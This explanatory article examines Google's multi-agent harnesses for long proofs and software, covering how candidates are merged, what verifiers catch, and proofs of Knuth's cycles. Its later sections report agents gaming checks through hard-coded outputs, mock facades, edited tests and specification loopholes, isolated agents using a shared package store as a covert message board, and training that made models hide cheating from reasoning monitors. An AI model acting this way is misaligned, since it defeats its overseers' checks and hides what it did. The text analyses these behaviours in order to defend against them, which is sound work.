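As a future improvement, Lin and colleagues propose letting the harness redraw a small part of the graph. It could split the failed section, insert a new one, or change the tasks and dependencies of nearby sections. If the redrawn part still gave the rest of the proof the same results, the agents could keep every finished section outside it.

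## How independent are the agents, and how are their ideas combined?

In the Long Proof pattern, Lin and colleagues use the same procedure for strategies, plans, sections and reviews of the complete proof. Several agents work without seeing one another's attempts, reviewers criticise the attempts, and other agents merge them until one version is left.

Agents that work separately can try more approaches. For the two-squares theorem, one agent might begin with the counting argument and another with complex numbers, so if the counting argument fails, work on the alternative has already started. Working separately also keeps one agent's mistakes from spreading to the others. If ten agents shared one conversation and the first wrongly declared a lemma false, the other nine would probably avoid using the lemma.

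How much this helps depends on how often the agents still make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of missing a certain gap. If five agents err independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the oversight comes from a weakness in the model they all run on, that chance could be close to 1 in 5. The chance for /teamwork is probably somewhere in between, but Google hasn't published a measurement.

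### Why a vote works badly for proofs

Voting can work well when a problem has a short answer, such as a number. Wrong calculations often give different numbers, so a number that comes up repeatedly is more likely to be right.

Attempts at a proof all reach the same conclusion, because the problem states it, so they have to be judged by their arguments. Several wrong arguments may share a gap even when the correct ones have nothing in common. Suppose eight of ten agents use the counting argument for the two-squares theorem but forget to show that *a* and *b* are not both zero. A vote would favour their version over a complete proof by one of the others. This is why Lin and colleagues consider a simple vote a poor guide to which proof is correct. In the final review, their harness rejects a proof for one concrete, fatal fault, however many reviewers approved it.

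Voting also can't correct errors in the attempts. If one attempt has the right idea but a wrong calculation, and another has the reverse, choosing either gives a wrong proof.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that combining attempts can beat choosing among them. Three older models, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, discussed problems as a team, using ways of working together that they had developed on earlier problems. Across five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for its strongest member alone. Choosing a correct answer whenever any member found one alone would have scored 59.0%. On one competition problem, all three models first gave wrong answers. One had found the central idea but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the result.

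The team held up to ten discussions of each problem, each organised differently, so extra attempts may explain part of its lead over the selector. The strongest member scored 58.7% with about as much computing as the whole team, which suggests that extra attempts don't explain the whole lead.

Pappu and colleagues also tested a second team on questions of knowledge and logic. It produced at least one correct candidate for 87.9% of the questions but submitted a correct answer for only 72.8%. Across eight benchmarks, teams gained most where correct reasoning was easy to tell from incorrect reasoning. An agent that merges unfinished proofs can likewise overlook the best idea it receives.

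### What makes the attempts differ

Agents that run on one model need some reason to produce different work. Lin and colleagues list five things that the harness can vary:

- **Seeds**, the starting values for the random choices a model makes as it writes.
- **Temperatures**, which control how often the model picks a less likely word.
- **Prompts**, which can ask agents to look at the problem from different perspectives.
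- **Tools**, such as the ability to run a program.
- **Assumed lines of attack**. For example, one agent might try induction while another looks for a counterexample.

The aim is for the agents' attempts to differ in ways that could change the mathematics, such as the main lemma they use, how they represent the problem, or where they locate the difficulty. With only a new seed, an agent may just reword the same argument. Telling it to try a particular approach seems more likely to produce a different argument, but Lin and colleagues don't report how much each source of variety contributes.

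All agents at a given stage present their work in the same format, such as the strategy card, so reviewers have specific claims to challenge and a merging agent can compare the candidates.

### Merging candidates in a tree

A single prompt containing all 32 strategies and at least one review of each would be unwieldy, so the harness merges them in steps. In each merge, an agent receives a small random sample of candidates with their reviews and writes a new candidate, which another agent reviews. The same candidate can be used in several merges. The new candidates are then merged in the next step, and the process repeats until only one remains.

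Suppose a step starts with *m*(current) candidates and produces *m*(next) new ones, each from a sample of *k*. The samples have *m*(next) × *k* places in total, so the average number of samples that include a given candidate is:

expected reuse = *m*(next) × *k* / *m*(current)

In their benchmark tests, Lin and colleagues explored strategies with a tree of widths (32, 16, 8, 5, 1) and samples of five. The figures in the last two columns below follow from this configuration and their sampling rule, but don't appear in their paper.

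| Cards available | New cards written | Expected reuse | Chance that no sample includes a given card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 2.5 | 6.6% |
| 16 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| 8 | 5 | 3.125 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

One round of exploration produces 62 cards, including the original 32, and at least 62 reviews. The later stages of the harness start with 16 candidates, so their trees have only the last three steps.

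The harness draws each sample separately. No candidate appears twice in the same sample, but different samples can overlap, and some candidates may not appear in any. At the first step, a sample of five leaves out any particular original strategy with probability 27/32, so the chance that all 16 samples leave it out is (27/32)¹⁶, or about 6.6%. On average, about two of the 32 original strategies drop out before any merging agent reads them. Later draws add only slightly to this loss, and over the whole tree about 7.7% of the original strategies have no path to the final card.

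The harness could avoid leaving out any cards by dividing them into separate groups, but each card would then have only one chance, and one bad merge could eliminate it. Overlapping samples give most cards several chances. The harness could also include every card at least once and fill the remaining places at random. The first step has 80 places for 32 cards, so this would require no extra merges. Lin and colleagues don't explain why they chose fully random samples.

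An agent merging strategies is instructed to write one new card rather than average the old ones or simply choose one of them. It should keep the narrowest concrete route that looks repairable, unless a reviewer has shown that the central idea fails. For each serious objection, it must drop or change the claim, give a specific mathematical reason why the objection is wrong, or pass the objection on unresolved.

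Keeping the reviews attached can also help repair other candidates. If a reviewer of one card notices that *a* and *b* might both be zero, the merging agent can fix the same gap in another card whose own reviewer missed it. In a vote, that objection would only have counted against the first candidate.

### How a minority idea can disappear

A strategy card holds at most three routes, so a new card made from a sample of five can keep only three of up to 15 routes. The full tree reduces 32 cards to one.

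The merging instructions allow agents to keep a useful minority route as a backup. But a backup may get less attention because reviewers examine the main route first, and the popular idea may look stronger simply because more agents have worked on it. If only one of the 32 original cards contains an idea, and each merging agent that reads it has a 50% chance of keeping it, the idea has about a 27% chance of disappearing at the first step, about four times the risk from random sampling alone.

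Lin and colleagues acknowledge that when many candidates are variants of one idea, a different approach may be lost before agents explore it properly. They suggest grouping strategies into clusters by central idea, then exploring, criticising and merging them within each cluster. Agents would compare the best strategies from each cluster only after that. For the two-squares theorem, ten versions of the counting argument would compete with one another, while agents developed the complex-number route separately.

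Lin and colleagues have tried this only in preliminary, unsystematic runs, which suggested that it could preserve productive minority ideas. They haven't settled how to form the clusters, how to divide the computing among them or when to merge them. Clustering would also set aside computing for bad ideas that happen to be unusual. And the method relies on a model to recognise when two strategies are really different, which may be hard if they use different notation for the same argument.

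Pappu and colleagues' knowledge team learned a discussion method that takes fewer resources to guard against losing good ideas. After the agents form a provisional consensus, one of them compares it with everyone's first attempt and brings back any well-supported claim that the group overlooked. All the agents then reconsider those claims before answering. Using this method, the agents solved the training question it came from and all five other training questions used to test it. Six questions are too few to show how often the method would save a good idea in a long proof.

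### Where independence ends

Agents that share a base model share its knowledge gaps. Changing the seed or temperature affects which of the model's ideas come up, but can't provide a technique the model has never learned. Mixing models may help. On TCS-Bench, a set of research-level proof problems, runs with two Gemini models each solved about 55%, and 77% of the problems were solved by at least one of the two. Running the same model twice might also have produced some of that gain.

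The agents are most independent in the first round of exploration. In later rounds, they share failed drafts, criticisms and a knowledge directory, which could make them all start from the same mistaken view of the problem. Lin and colleagues mention another system, Momus, that handles stalled proofs differently. It extracts the key conjectures and asks new agents to try to both prove and disprove each one, without showing them the earlier agents' reasoning.

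Agreement between cards also becomes less informative as merging proceeds. After two merging steps in the 32-strategy tree, the average card descends from about 18 of the original strategies. If all eight cards at that level favour the same route, they are far from eight independent opinions, because they drew on much of the same material.

Separation can also fail if agents find a way to communicate. Pappu and colleagues report that in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a shared store of software packages as a message board. About 1,200 agents took part, sharing discoveries and assigning one another work. The restrictions on files and tools that Cornelißen reports for /teamwork should make this harder, but Google hasn't explained how strictly it separates agents working on the same task.

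### A system in which the agents share more

Another group at Google encourages its agents to share ideas. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) used teams of agents to find programs that need fewer resources on future quantum computers. For most problems, they measured resource use by multiplying the number of qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) by the number of T gates, a type of operation that takes a lot of resources on a quantum computer with error correction.

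Researchers first specify in Lean what the program must do and how to measure its cost. They then launch several teams with general instructions to reduce that cost, but no ideas specific to the problem. Each researcher decides how to organise a team, which can be a single agent or a hierarchy with agents working on different parts of the program.

The teams share their work in two ways:

- **A wiki** holds the best verified program for each problem, reusable Lean lemmas, and reviewed notes on promising ideas and dead ends. A new team can start from the best program instead of from scratch.
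- **Scheduled conferences** let teams criticise proposals and discuss conjectures that nobody has proved.

An idea from a conference counts as a result only after a team has turned it into a program with a proof, and a separate verifier has checked that proof against the original specification. The verifier also checks that the agents haven't changed the theorem, its definitions or the permitted assumptions.

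Because of this check, a team can build on another's Lean lemma without rereading the proof. That would be risky with an entry in Stellar Colosseum's knowledge directory, where proofs are written in ordinary English. But a Lean proof is less useful if its specification is flawed. Shirobokov and colleagues found that some agents had exploited the way a specification counted a certain type of gate, improving their official score without improving the program. Researchers and agent teams had to revise specifications to close such loopholes.

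The system cut the resources needed for three scientific simulations by factors of about 12, 8 and 2.5. The simulations concern nuclear fusion, a chemical reaction driven by light, and an enzyme that breaks down medicines. The resulting programs still need far more than the first error-corrected quantum computers should have.

Shirobokov and colleagues also traced where the improvements came from. Averaged over the three simulations, from the time that both channels were in use:

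| Origin of the idea | Share of the cost reduction |
|---|---|
| The team's own work | 61% |
| Conferences | 24% |
| Other teams' wiki entries or Lean files | 15% |

The share from other teams varied from 13% for the fusion problem to 63% for the enzyme. Seven teams worked on the light-driven reaction. The record changed hands eight times after the first team's initial run, and the final program combined techniques from three teams. Its largest single improvement, a 34% cut in cost, began as one team's conference proposal, which another team refined and proved. Failures also helped, as when a note proving that a shortcut couldn't work stopped two other teams' proposals.

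These figures suggest that sharing helped, but they don't show what isolated teams would have achieved. A team that borrowed an idea might have found it alone later, or found something better because it hadn't seen the current record. Shirobokov and colleagues don't report a comparison with teams that had no wiki or conferences, and they acknowledge that it is often hard to separate credit. Verification also can't keep the search varied. If every new team starts from the best program so far, the teams may all refine one design and miss a better one that would look worse at first.

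The message board in Antigravity's /swarm command, which Google offers as a preview, also allows more direct sharing than Long Proof does. Google announced the command together with Gemini 4 Carbon, the model Shirobokov and colleagues used in their large-scale runs. A message board lets an agent warn the others about a dead end immediately, but a wrong warning can spread just as fast. If /swarm's verifier checks only finished work, not messages, a mistaken post could mislead the whole group before any work is checked.

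## What does the verification step catch, and what gets past it?

Google's agents produce many candidates for each task, and most of them are flawed, so how far a finished result can be trusted depends on how it was checked. Cornelißen lists four kinds of checks run by programs in the November version of /teamwork, and Stellar Colosseum adds AI reviewers.

| Verifier | What it receives | Verdict | What it catches | What it misses |
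|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | A program, some inputs and the expected outputs | Pass or fail on each test | Wrong output on a tested input | Errors on all other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Simulator | A design or program, and the conditions to simulate | Predicted behaviour, such as speed or energy use | Designs that fail under those conditions | Anything the simulator models badly or leaves out |
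| Hardware counters | A program running on a real processor | Counts of clock cycles, memory accesses and similar events | Slow or wasteful code | Wrong answers, and slowness on other inputs or machines |
| Lean | A formal statement and a formal proof | Accepted or rejected | Any step that doesn't follow | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| AI reviewer | Any text or code, finished or not | A list of faults and an overall judgement | Many kinds of fault, including bad plans | Faults that the model overlooks |

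### Test suites, simulators and hardware counters

A test suite covers only a tiny share of a program's possible inputs. A century contains more than 600 million pairs of a start date and a later end date, so a thousand tests of the bicycle shop's Dates module would cover fewer than two pairs in every million. Testing is still useful because a good test represents many similar cases. If the module handles one ordinary week correctly, it probably handles the others.

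The errors that remain tend to be in cases nobody thought of. For example, a module that treats every fourth year as a leap year is correct for all dates from 1901 to 2099 but wrong in 2100, which is not a leap year. It would pass any test suite that used only recent dates.

The tests may also be wrong. In a translation from one programming language to another, the tests come with the original program, so they may force the new version to reproduce an old bug. And most test suites don't measure whether code is fast, secure or easy to maintain. When agents translated the video decoder libgav1 into Rust, the first version ran four times slower than the original, which tests of the output alone would miss.

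Hardware counters can catch that kind of fault. A processor can count events such as clock cycles, completed instructions and failed attempts to find data in its fastest memory, and these counts often point to the cause of the slowness. They don't show whether the output is correct, so a sorting function that returned its input unsorted would still measure as very fast. The counts also apply only to the processor and inputs tested, and other programs running at the same time can change them, so confirming a small improvement takes repeated measurements.

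A simulator lets agents test something that would be slow or expensive to build, such as a molecule or a computer chip. Cornelißen doesn't say which simulators Google used as verifiers, but one that the agents built themselves gives an idea of how accurate a good one can be. In August, Google reported that the simulated processor's timing differed from that of real hardware by 0.71%. If a team used this simulator to judge a change that made a program 0.5% faster, the error would be larger than the improvement. The error might be the same before and after the change and cancel out, but only a measurement on the real processor could confirm that.

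Trying many candidates makes this problem worse. If agents simulate 1,000 designs and keep the one with the best score, that design is probably good, but its score will usually be too high, even if the simulator is right on average, because picking the top score favors designs that the simulator overrates. The same happens with noisy measurements of speed. The remedy is to test the winner again in a different way, preferably under real conditions.

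### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean leaves the least unchecked of the five, because an accepted proof covers every case of the formal statement, not just the cases somebody tested. This is useful for software as well as mathematics. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* describes how AI and Lean are helping to automate proofs that programs are correct, which traditionally took specialists. A proof about the Dates module could cover all 600 million pairs if somebody had defined exactly what the right number of days is.

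A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because the theorem may be false, the proof may have a gap, or the proof may only have skipped a step that any mathematician would accept.

The bigger difficulty is that Lean compares the proof with the formal statement and has no access to the question that a person had in mind. The two can come apart in small ways that are easy to overlook. Someone writing the two-squares theorem in Lean could go wrong in several ways:

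- **The wrong kind of number.** If the formal statement lets *a* and *b* be any real numbers instead of whole numbers, then *a* = √*p* and *b* = 0 always work. Lean would accept this one-line proof of a true but worthless theorem.
- **Conditions that nothing satisfies.** The theorem is about primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and a typing error might change the 1 to 0. No prime is a multiple of 4, so the statement would apply to no numbers at all, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about them.
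- **A familiar symbol with an unfamiliar meaning.** Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Step 2 of the proof needs *a* − *xb* to be a multiple of *p*. If *p* is 13, *x* is 8, and *a* and *b* are both 1, the answer should be −7, which isn't a multiple of 13. With natural numbers it is 0, which is a multiple of everything.

The agents would discover the subtraction error if they went on to formalise the rest of the proof, because step 3 requires *a*² + *b*² to be a multiple of 13, and 1 + 1 is not. But no later step would expose a mistake in the final statement, so a person needs to read that statement and every definition it uses especially carefully. This is still much less work than reading the proof, which can be many times longer.

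Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. An AI reviewer can compare the two, but the result then depends on a weaker check than Lean's. The loopholes that agents exploited in the quantum-computing project show that this risk is real.

### What AI reviewers look for

AI reviewers do most of the checking in Stellar Colosseum. Lin and colleagues have them look for six groups of faults:

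- counterexamples, and trouble in boundary cases;
- invalid implications, and assumptions that become stronger partway through without any notice;
- circular reasoning, and reliance on results that the proof doesn't list;
- misuse of a theorem, a calculation or a published source;
- a proved statement that differs from the target;
- missing assumptions, or missing results that later sections need.

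Circular reasoning can be hard to spot because every calculation in it may be right. Section 1 of the two-squares proof has to find a number *x* for which *x*² + 1 is a multiple of *p*. Suppose a solver writes:

*Let p = a² + b². Choose x so that xb leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. Then x² + 1 is a multiple of p.*

For 13 = 3² + 2², this gives *x* = 8, because 8 × 2 = 16 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 13, and 8² + 1 = 65 is a multiple of 13. But the first sentence assumes that *p* is a sum of two squares, which is the theorem itself. Testing examples would not expose this fault, because the recipe works for every prime that the theorem covers. A reviewer can catch it only by tracing which steps depend on which.

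A proof of the wrong statement can be just as convincing. Suppose the last section needs to show that *a*² + *b*² equals *p*, but it shows only that the sum is a multiple of *p* and ends as if the theorem were proved. Each line may follow from the one before, but 8² + 1² = 65 is a multiple of 13 without being equal to 13. The proof still has to show that the sum is less than 2*p*. A reviewer that checked only whether each line followed would approve this argument, so it also has to compare the last line with the original question.

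The published prompts direct reviewers to where a mistake would do the most damage. A reviewer of a strategy starts with the weakest lemma the main route needs and, where possible, suggests a quick test that would show whether the lemma holds. A reviewer of a section looks first for errors such as a bound in the wrong direction, a missing factor or a dropped condition.

Reviewers also have to distinguish a doubtful strategy from a false one. They can decide that a strategy survives, needs to be weakened or repaired, should be dropped, or is false. To call it false, they need a valid argument or a test that other agents can repeat. If a program crashes while looking for a counterexample, the crash doesn't count as evidence that the strategy is false. Otherwise, a bug in a reviewer's own code might end a promising line of work.

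The agent that checks the whole proof may also run small programs, but only to try to disprove a claim, not to repair it. For example, it might test a formula on the first thousand primes. The computer does the arithmetic, which removes one source of error, but the model still chooses the test, which may be poor or have little to do with the claim. Reviewers are instructed to check for this when a solver relies on a calculation.

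Reviewers of this kind find real gaps. AI Beat (2026) describes a case from AI Co-Mathematician, a different Google system. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, used it on a problem about finite groups from the Kourovka Notebook, a list of open problems kept since 1965. The system wrote a proof, a reviewer agent pointed out a gap, and Lackenby realised how to fill it. The system then completed the proof.

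One success doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors. Lin and colleagues tested AI critiques on a benchmark and found them good but imperfect at separating correct proofs from incorrect ones. They haven't published a miss rate for the reviewers that worked on open problems. That rate would be hard to measure because someone would first have to find the errors the reviewers missed.

### Why one fault outweighs many approvals

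If an essential step in a proof fails and nothing can replace it, the theorem is unproved, however good the rest of the proof is.

Objections also contain more information than approvals. Suppose 15 reviewers approve the two-squares proof and one writes that section 3 uses *x* for the prime 5, while section 1 finds *x* only for primes above 100. Anyone can check this by reading the two sections. An approval can't be checked this way, because it means only that a reviewer noticed nothing wrong. If the objection is right, the proof has a gap no matter how many reviewers approved it.

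The final review in Stellar Colosseum follows this logic. Agents merge criticisms that make the same point and keep every other substantive one.

Letting one fault decide the outcome increases the risk of rejecting good proofs. The final review starts with 16 separate assessments. If each had a 10% chance of reporting a fatal fault that wasn't there, and these mistakes were independent, a correct proof would have an 81% chance of facing at least one false objection. Other agents criticise the assessments before merging them, which gives some protection against this. Lin and colleagues don't report how many correct proofs the harness rejects. Being strict still seems right, because a false rejection mostly wastes computing, while a false acceptance can put a wrong theorem into circulation.

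Finding no fault, on the other hand, doesn't prove that there is none. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Similarly, in Knuth's cycles, a problem about routes through a three-dimensional grid, a computer check of one construction up to size 2,000 left infinitely many larger sizes unproved.

Clean reviews are still some evidence that a proof is correct. Suppose half of the proofs that reach the reviewers are wrong, and the reviewers never object to a correct one. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of the wrong proofs, five clean reviews would cut the chance of an error from 50% to about 1%.

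But suppose one in five wrong proofs contains a mistake that the model can't recognise. Then the chance that a proof is wrong never falls below about 17%, however many clean reviews it gets. Reducing the risk further would take a check by a different model, a program or a person.

### What running the code added on Codeforces

Lin and colleagues used 222 Codeforces problems from contests between April and October 2025 to test how much a program check adds to AI review. The harness, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, divided each problem into steps and then wrote a C++ program.

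In one configuration, the harness never ran the programs, so the agents had to judge them by reasoning alone. In the other, a tool compiled each program and ran it on the problem's sample inputs and on extra inputs the model made up. The tool reported whether the program passed, how long it took and how much memory it used, and the agents could use these results to revise it.

Lin and colleagues then graded the programs on hidden tests that the harness could not access. A program counted as a solution only if it passed all of them.

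| Configuration | Solved | Failed | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without running the code | 213 | 9 | 3918 |
| With running the code | 218 | 4 | 4263 |

The 213 may be the more surprising number. In that configuration, 96% of the programs passed, although nothing had compiled them before the final grading and a missing semicolon would have been enough to fail. Twenty-six of the problems had an estimated difficulty of at least 3400, a level very few human contestants reach, and the harness must have solved at least 17 of those without running any code.

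This doesn't show how much the AI reviewers contributed, because Lin and colleagues don't give a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone on the same problems. The model might have produced some or most of the 213 without the harness.

Running the code increased the number of problems solved by five. That is only about 2% of the 222 problems, but it cut the number of failures from nine to four. Running a program can reveal errors that someone reading it may miss, such as a list index that is off by one or code that is too slow. For 2084F, a program that compared every pair of numbers might pass all the small examples and then run out of time on the longest lists. Lin and colleagues don't say which kinds of error accounted for the gain.

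The tool may not be responsible for the full gain of five problems. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and Lin and colleagues report no repeat runs. They also don't say which problems each configuration solved. The second configuration may have solved five of the nine problems that the first failed, and still solved every problem that the first did. At the other extreme, it may have solved all nine but failed four that the first had solved.

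If the tool made no difference, each problem whose outcome changed would be equally likely to go from failed to solved or from solved to failed. If only five problems changed, the chance that all five improved by luck would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. If 13 changed, the chance of at least nine improvements would be about 13%. The scores are therefore only moderate evidence that the tool helped. There is also good reason to expect that compiling and running a program helps, so the tool probably caused at least some of the gain.

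Some of the benefit may have come from extra revision rather than the information itself, because a program that failed a test could go back for more work. Lin and colleagues don't compare how much computing the two configurations used.

The ratings look more dramatic, with a jump of 345 points, but they contain no further evidence. Lin and colleagues assume that a contestant with rating *x* solves a problem of difficulty *r* with probability

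*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r* − *x*)/400)).

They add up these probabilities for all 222 problems and choose the *x* for which the total equals the number the harness solved. The rating therefore depends on how many problems the harness solved, not which ones. Because there are so few failures, a small change in their number changes the rating a lot. Lin and colleagues say the rating shouldn't be read as an official Codeforces rating.

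The experiment also gives little evidence about larger software. Contest problems come with exact specifications, and their solutions are usually short enough for a reviewer to read in full. An operating system is too large for that, and many of its faults appear only when several parts run together, so running the code probably matters much more there. On Codeforces, 213 problems were already solved, so a tool could have added at most nine.

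### How agents can pass a check without doing the work

Google wrote in May that when a task is too hard, language models may produce code that makes the tests pass without doing what the tests are meant to check. They can do this in several ways.

- **Hard-coded outputs.** Suppose a test starts the operating system, asks how much memory is free and expects the answer 512 megabytes. A function that always returns 512 will pass, whatever is in the memory.
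- **Empty stand-ins**, which Google calls mock facades. A test might save a file and read it back. An agent could pass it without writing a file system, by keeping the text in memory for a moment. After a restart, the file would be gone.
- **Edited tests.** An agent that can change the test files can alter an expected answer, delete a test that fails, or mark it as one to skip.

Lean allows similar tricks. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and get only a warning, or declare a claim to be an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Both are normal tools for work in progress, but they let a file compile with claims left unproved. A verifier therefore has to check which assumptions the final theorem relies on, as well as whether the file compiles.

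The agents that built Google's operating system took a different shortcut by using conversations from earlier runs, which Google's engineers had forgotten to delete. The engineers discovered this after the agents took suspiciously little time to produce the first complete system that built successfully. Google then added what it calls anti-cheating measures and guardrails, and started again. It says the system it presented in May came from a fresh run.

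Testing whether the resulting operating system worked would not have exposed this because, as far as Google's account shows, the system was real and could have passed. People had to recognise from how long the work took that something was wrong.

Whether reusing the old conversations counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the run. Google wanted to show that agents could build an operating system from nothing, so the reuse spoiled the experiment. A customer who only wanted a working operating system might be pleased that the agents had used earlier work. Explorers in the same team are told to read the logs of previous attempts within a run, so the agents may have treated the old conversations the same way.

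Deleting those records doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Google points out that many simple operating systems are publicly available, and asked whether its agents had shown real intelligence or "just regurgitation". Passing a test suite doesn't settle this, because copied code can pass the same tests as original code.

### How to make cheating harder

Google's main defence in the May design is the Auditor, which examines the code without running it (static analysis) and looks for signs of cheating rather than ordinary bugs. A program needs to pass both the audit and the tests, because an honest but faulty file system could pass the audit, and the stand-in that keeps text in memory could pass the tests.

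Google hasn't published the Auditor's rules. A static check could look for functions that ignore their inputs, or for unusual numbers that appear in both the code and the expected test results. Either rule might catch the function that always returns 512. A program that looked up the expected answers in a data file with a harmless-looking name would be harder to detect. False alarms are also likely, because legitimate code contains fixed values too, such as the number of days in each month. The Auditor is an agent, so it probably relies partly on the model's judgement to decide which cases are suspicious.

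Making the final audit compulsory makes sense because the Orchestrator knows the work largely from reports. It may accept a Worker's false report that the file system is finished and the tests pass. But if an audit runs only at the end, agents may already have built many other parts on top of a fake one. Google's phrase "final audit" suggests that Auditors also work earlier in the run, but Google doesn't say when, or what happens if the last audit fails.

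It is also unclear what now prevents agents from reading old conversations. Google introduced the Auditor to counter cheating, but analyzing the finished code can't reveal what an agent read while writing it. Preventing this requires limits on access, such as an empty workspace for each run and permission to open only certain files. The narrow access that Cornelißen reports for the November version would help. Lin and colleagues took a similar precaution by turning off Stellar Colosseum's internet access when they tried it on a geometry problem that another AI system had already solved.

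A simpler problem is that agents can change the tests used to check their work. The Rewrite pattern forbids changes to the original tests, and Cornelißen recommends that programmers who don't use Antigravity protect their tests too. They can make the test files read-only, or make sure that any change to them stands out when a person reviews the code.

An agent that can use a terminal may be able to switch off a read-only setting, so it is safer to keep a clean copy of the tests where the agent can't change it and use that copy for the final check. Cornelißen doesn't say how Google enforces its rule.

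Protecting the tests stops an agent from editing them, but an agent that can read them can still hard-code the answers. Hidden tests make this much harder because an agent can't copy an expected answer it hasn't seen, and a fake solution that works for the visible examples will probably fail on others. The final grading on Codeforces is therefore better evidence than the tests the harness ran itself.

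The agents can't use hidden tests to find and fix bugs, because if they could submit a program repeatedly and see each result, they could gradually work out what the tests contained. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues used the hidden tests only for the final grading and gave the agents separate inputs to practise on.

Translation projects have an advantage here because the original program can supply new tests. A verifier can run both versions on the same random inputs and compare the outputs. It can generate new inputs for every check, so agents have no fixed list of answers to copy. This method still misses cases that the random inputs rarely reach, and it treats the original program's bugs as correct behavior.

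Another possible defence is to read agents' written reasoning for admissions that they are taking a shortcut. This becomes less reliable if training has discouraged such admissions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was not part of any production model, so these figures don't describe the agents in /teamwork, but they are a good reason to check the code or proof itself, even when the reasoning behind it looks honest.

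## Which mathematical problems has it helped to solve, and how were the proofs checked?

Google's result on Knuth's cycles is the easiest of its mathematical results to trace, because several people and AI models worked on the problem in public before Google's agents did. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, came across the problem while writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes the progress made up to early March.

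### The puzzle

The puzzle uses a cube of points with *m* points along each edge. Three arrows lead out of every point, each raising a different coordinate by 1. An arrow from the last point in a row goes back to the first. The goal is to colour every arrow red, green or blue so that each colour forms a single closed route through all *m*³ points. For *m* = 3, that means dividing 81 arrows into three routes of 27.

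It is easy to give every point one red arrow in and one red arrow out, but the red arrows may then form several small loops instead of one big loop.

The puzzle has no solution for *m* = 2. Knuth solved it for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers found solutions by computer for every size from 4 to 16, but neither had a rule that worked for all sizes. Stappers gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found a rule for odd sizes after about an hour. Stappers tested the rule for all odd sizes up to 101, and Knuth proved that it works for every odd size.

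Knuth's proof shows why it matters that *m* is odd. While the first route passes through the points whose first coordinate is 0, it repeatedly reaches points whose coordinates add up to a multiple of *m*. Each time, the third coordinate is 2 higher than the time before. If *m* is 5, steps of 2 go through 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, so every value comes up. If *m* is 6, they go through only 0, 2 and 4 before returning to 0, so half of the values are missing and the argument fails.

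Even sizes therefore needed a different rule. Claude solved sizes 4, 6 and 8 but found no pattern connecting them. Another friend of Knuth's, Ho Boon Suan, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to get a rule for all even sizes from 8 up. On 6 March, GPT-5.4 Pro produced *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), a 14-page paper that Ho did not have to edit. It sorts the points into *m* layers by the sum of their coordinates. Every arrow leads to the next layer, so a route returns to its starting layer after *m* steps. It is then enough to prove that these returns visit all *m*² points of the layer in one loop.

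This and the known solutions for 4 and 6 settled the puzzle for every size above 2. Almost six months later, Google listed the puzzle among the open problems its agents had solved.

### Two simpler rules and two long proofs

The rule from GPT-5.3-Codex was complicated, but Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with both GPT and Claude, had found a much simpler one for even sizes. According to Lin and colleagues, a computer check had confirmed the simpler rule up to *m* = 2000, where the cube has 8 billion points, but nobody had proved it for every even size.

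Knuth's work on odd sizes suggests how reliable such a check is. He took the 11,502 single routes through the cube for *m* = 3 and extended each to larger odd sizes in a standard way. Only 1,012 still gave a complete route at size 5. One of the failures returned to its starting point after 75 of the 125 points. Another 16 failed at size 7, and the remaining 996 work for every odd size. Every rule that failed in this family did so by size 7, so a rule for even sizes that has worked up to 2000 is very probably right. But the 16 routes that failed at size 7 had passed at size 5, and only a proof can rule out a failure above 2000.

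A note by Brenner, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff introduced a second simple rule, and Google's Stellar Colosseum agents wrote a 46-page proof for Aquino-Michaels's rule and a 75-page proof for the new one. Each rule is short but has exceptions at the edges of the cube. A proof has to show that these exceptions fit together at every even size, that every arrow gets exactly one colour, and that no colour splits into shorter loops. This work suits the Long Proof stages because it has many cases that must agree with one another. Both proofs are longer than the one for the complicated rule, which GPT-5.4 Pro proved in 14 pages.

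### Which proof did Lean verify?

In its August post, Google described the result as "verified in Lean with 40+ page proofs" but did not say which rule the Lean proof covers. In September, Lin and colleagues called both long texts "proof drafts" and did not mention Lean in connection with either.

| Sizes | Source of the rule | Proof | Known check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Claude Opus 4.6 | Knuth | Lean |
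| Even, from 8 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Pro, 14 pages | Knuth called it "apparently flawless" |
| Even, first simple rule | Aquino-Michaels, with GPT and Claude | Stellar Colosseum, 46 pages | Possibly Lean |
| Even, second simple rule | Brenner and colleagues' note | Stellar Colosseum, 75 pages | Possibly Lean |

Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, wrote the Lean proof in the first row without Google's agents. Morrison had formalised Knuth's argument for odd sizes by 4 March.

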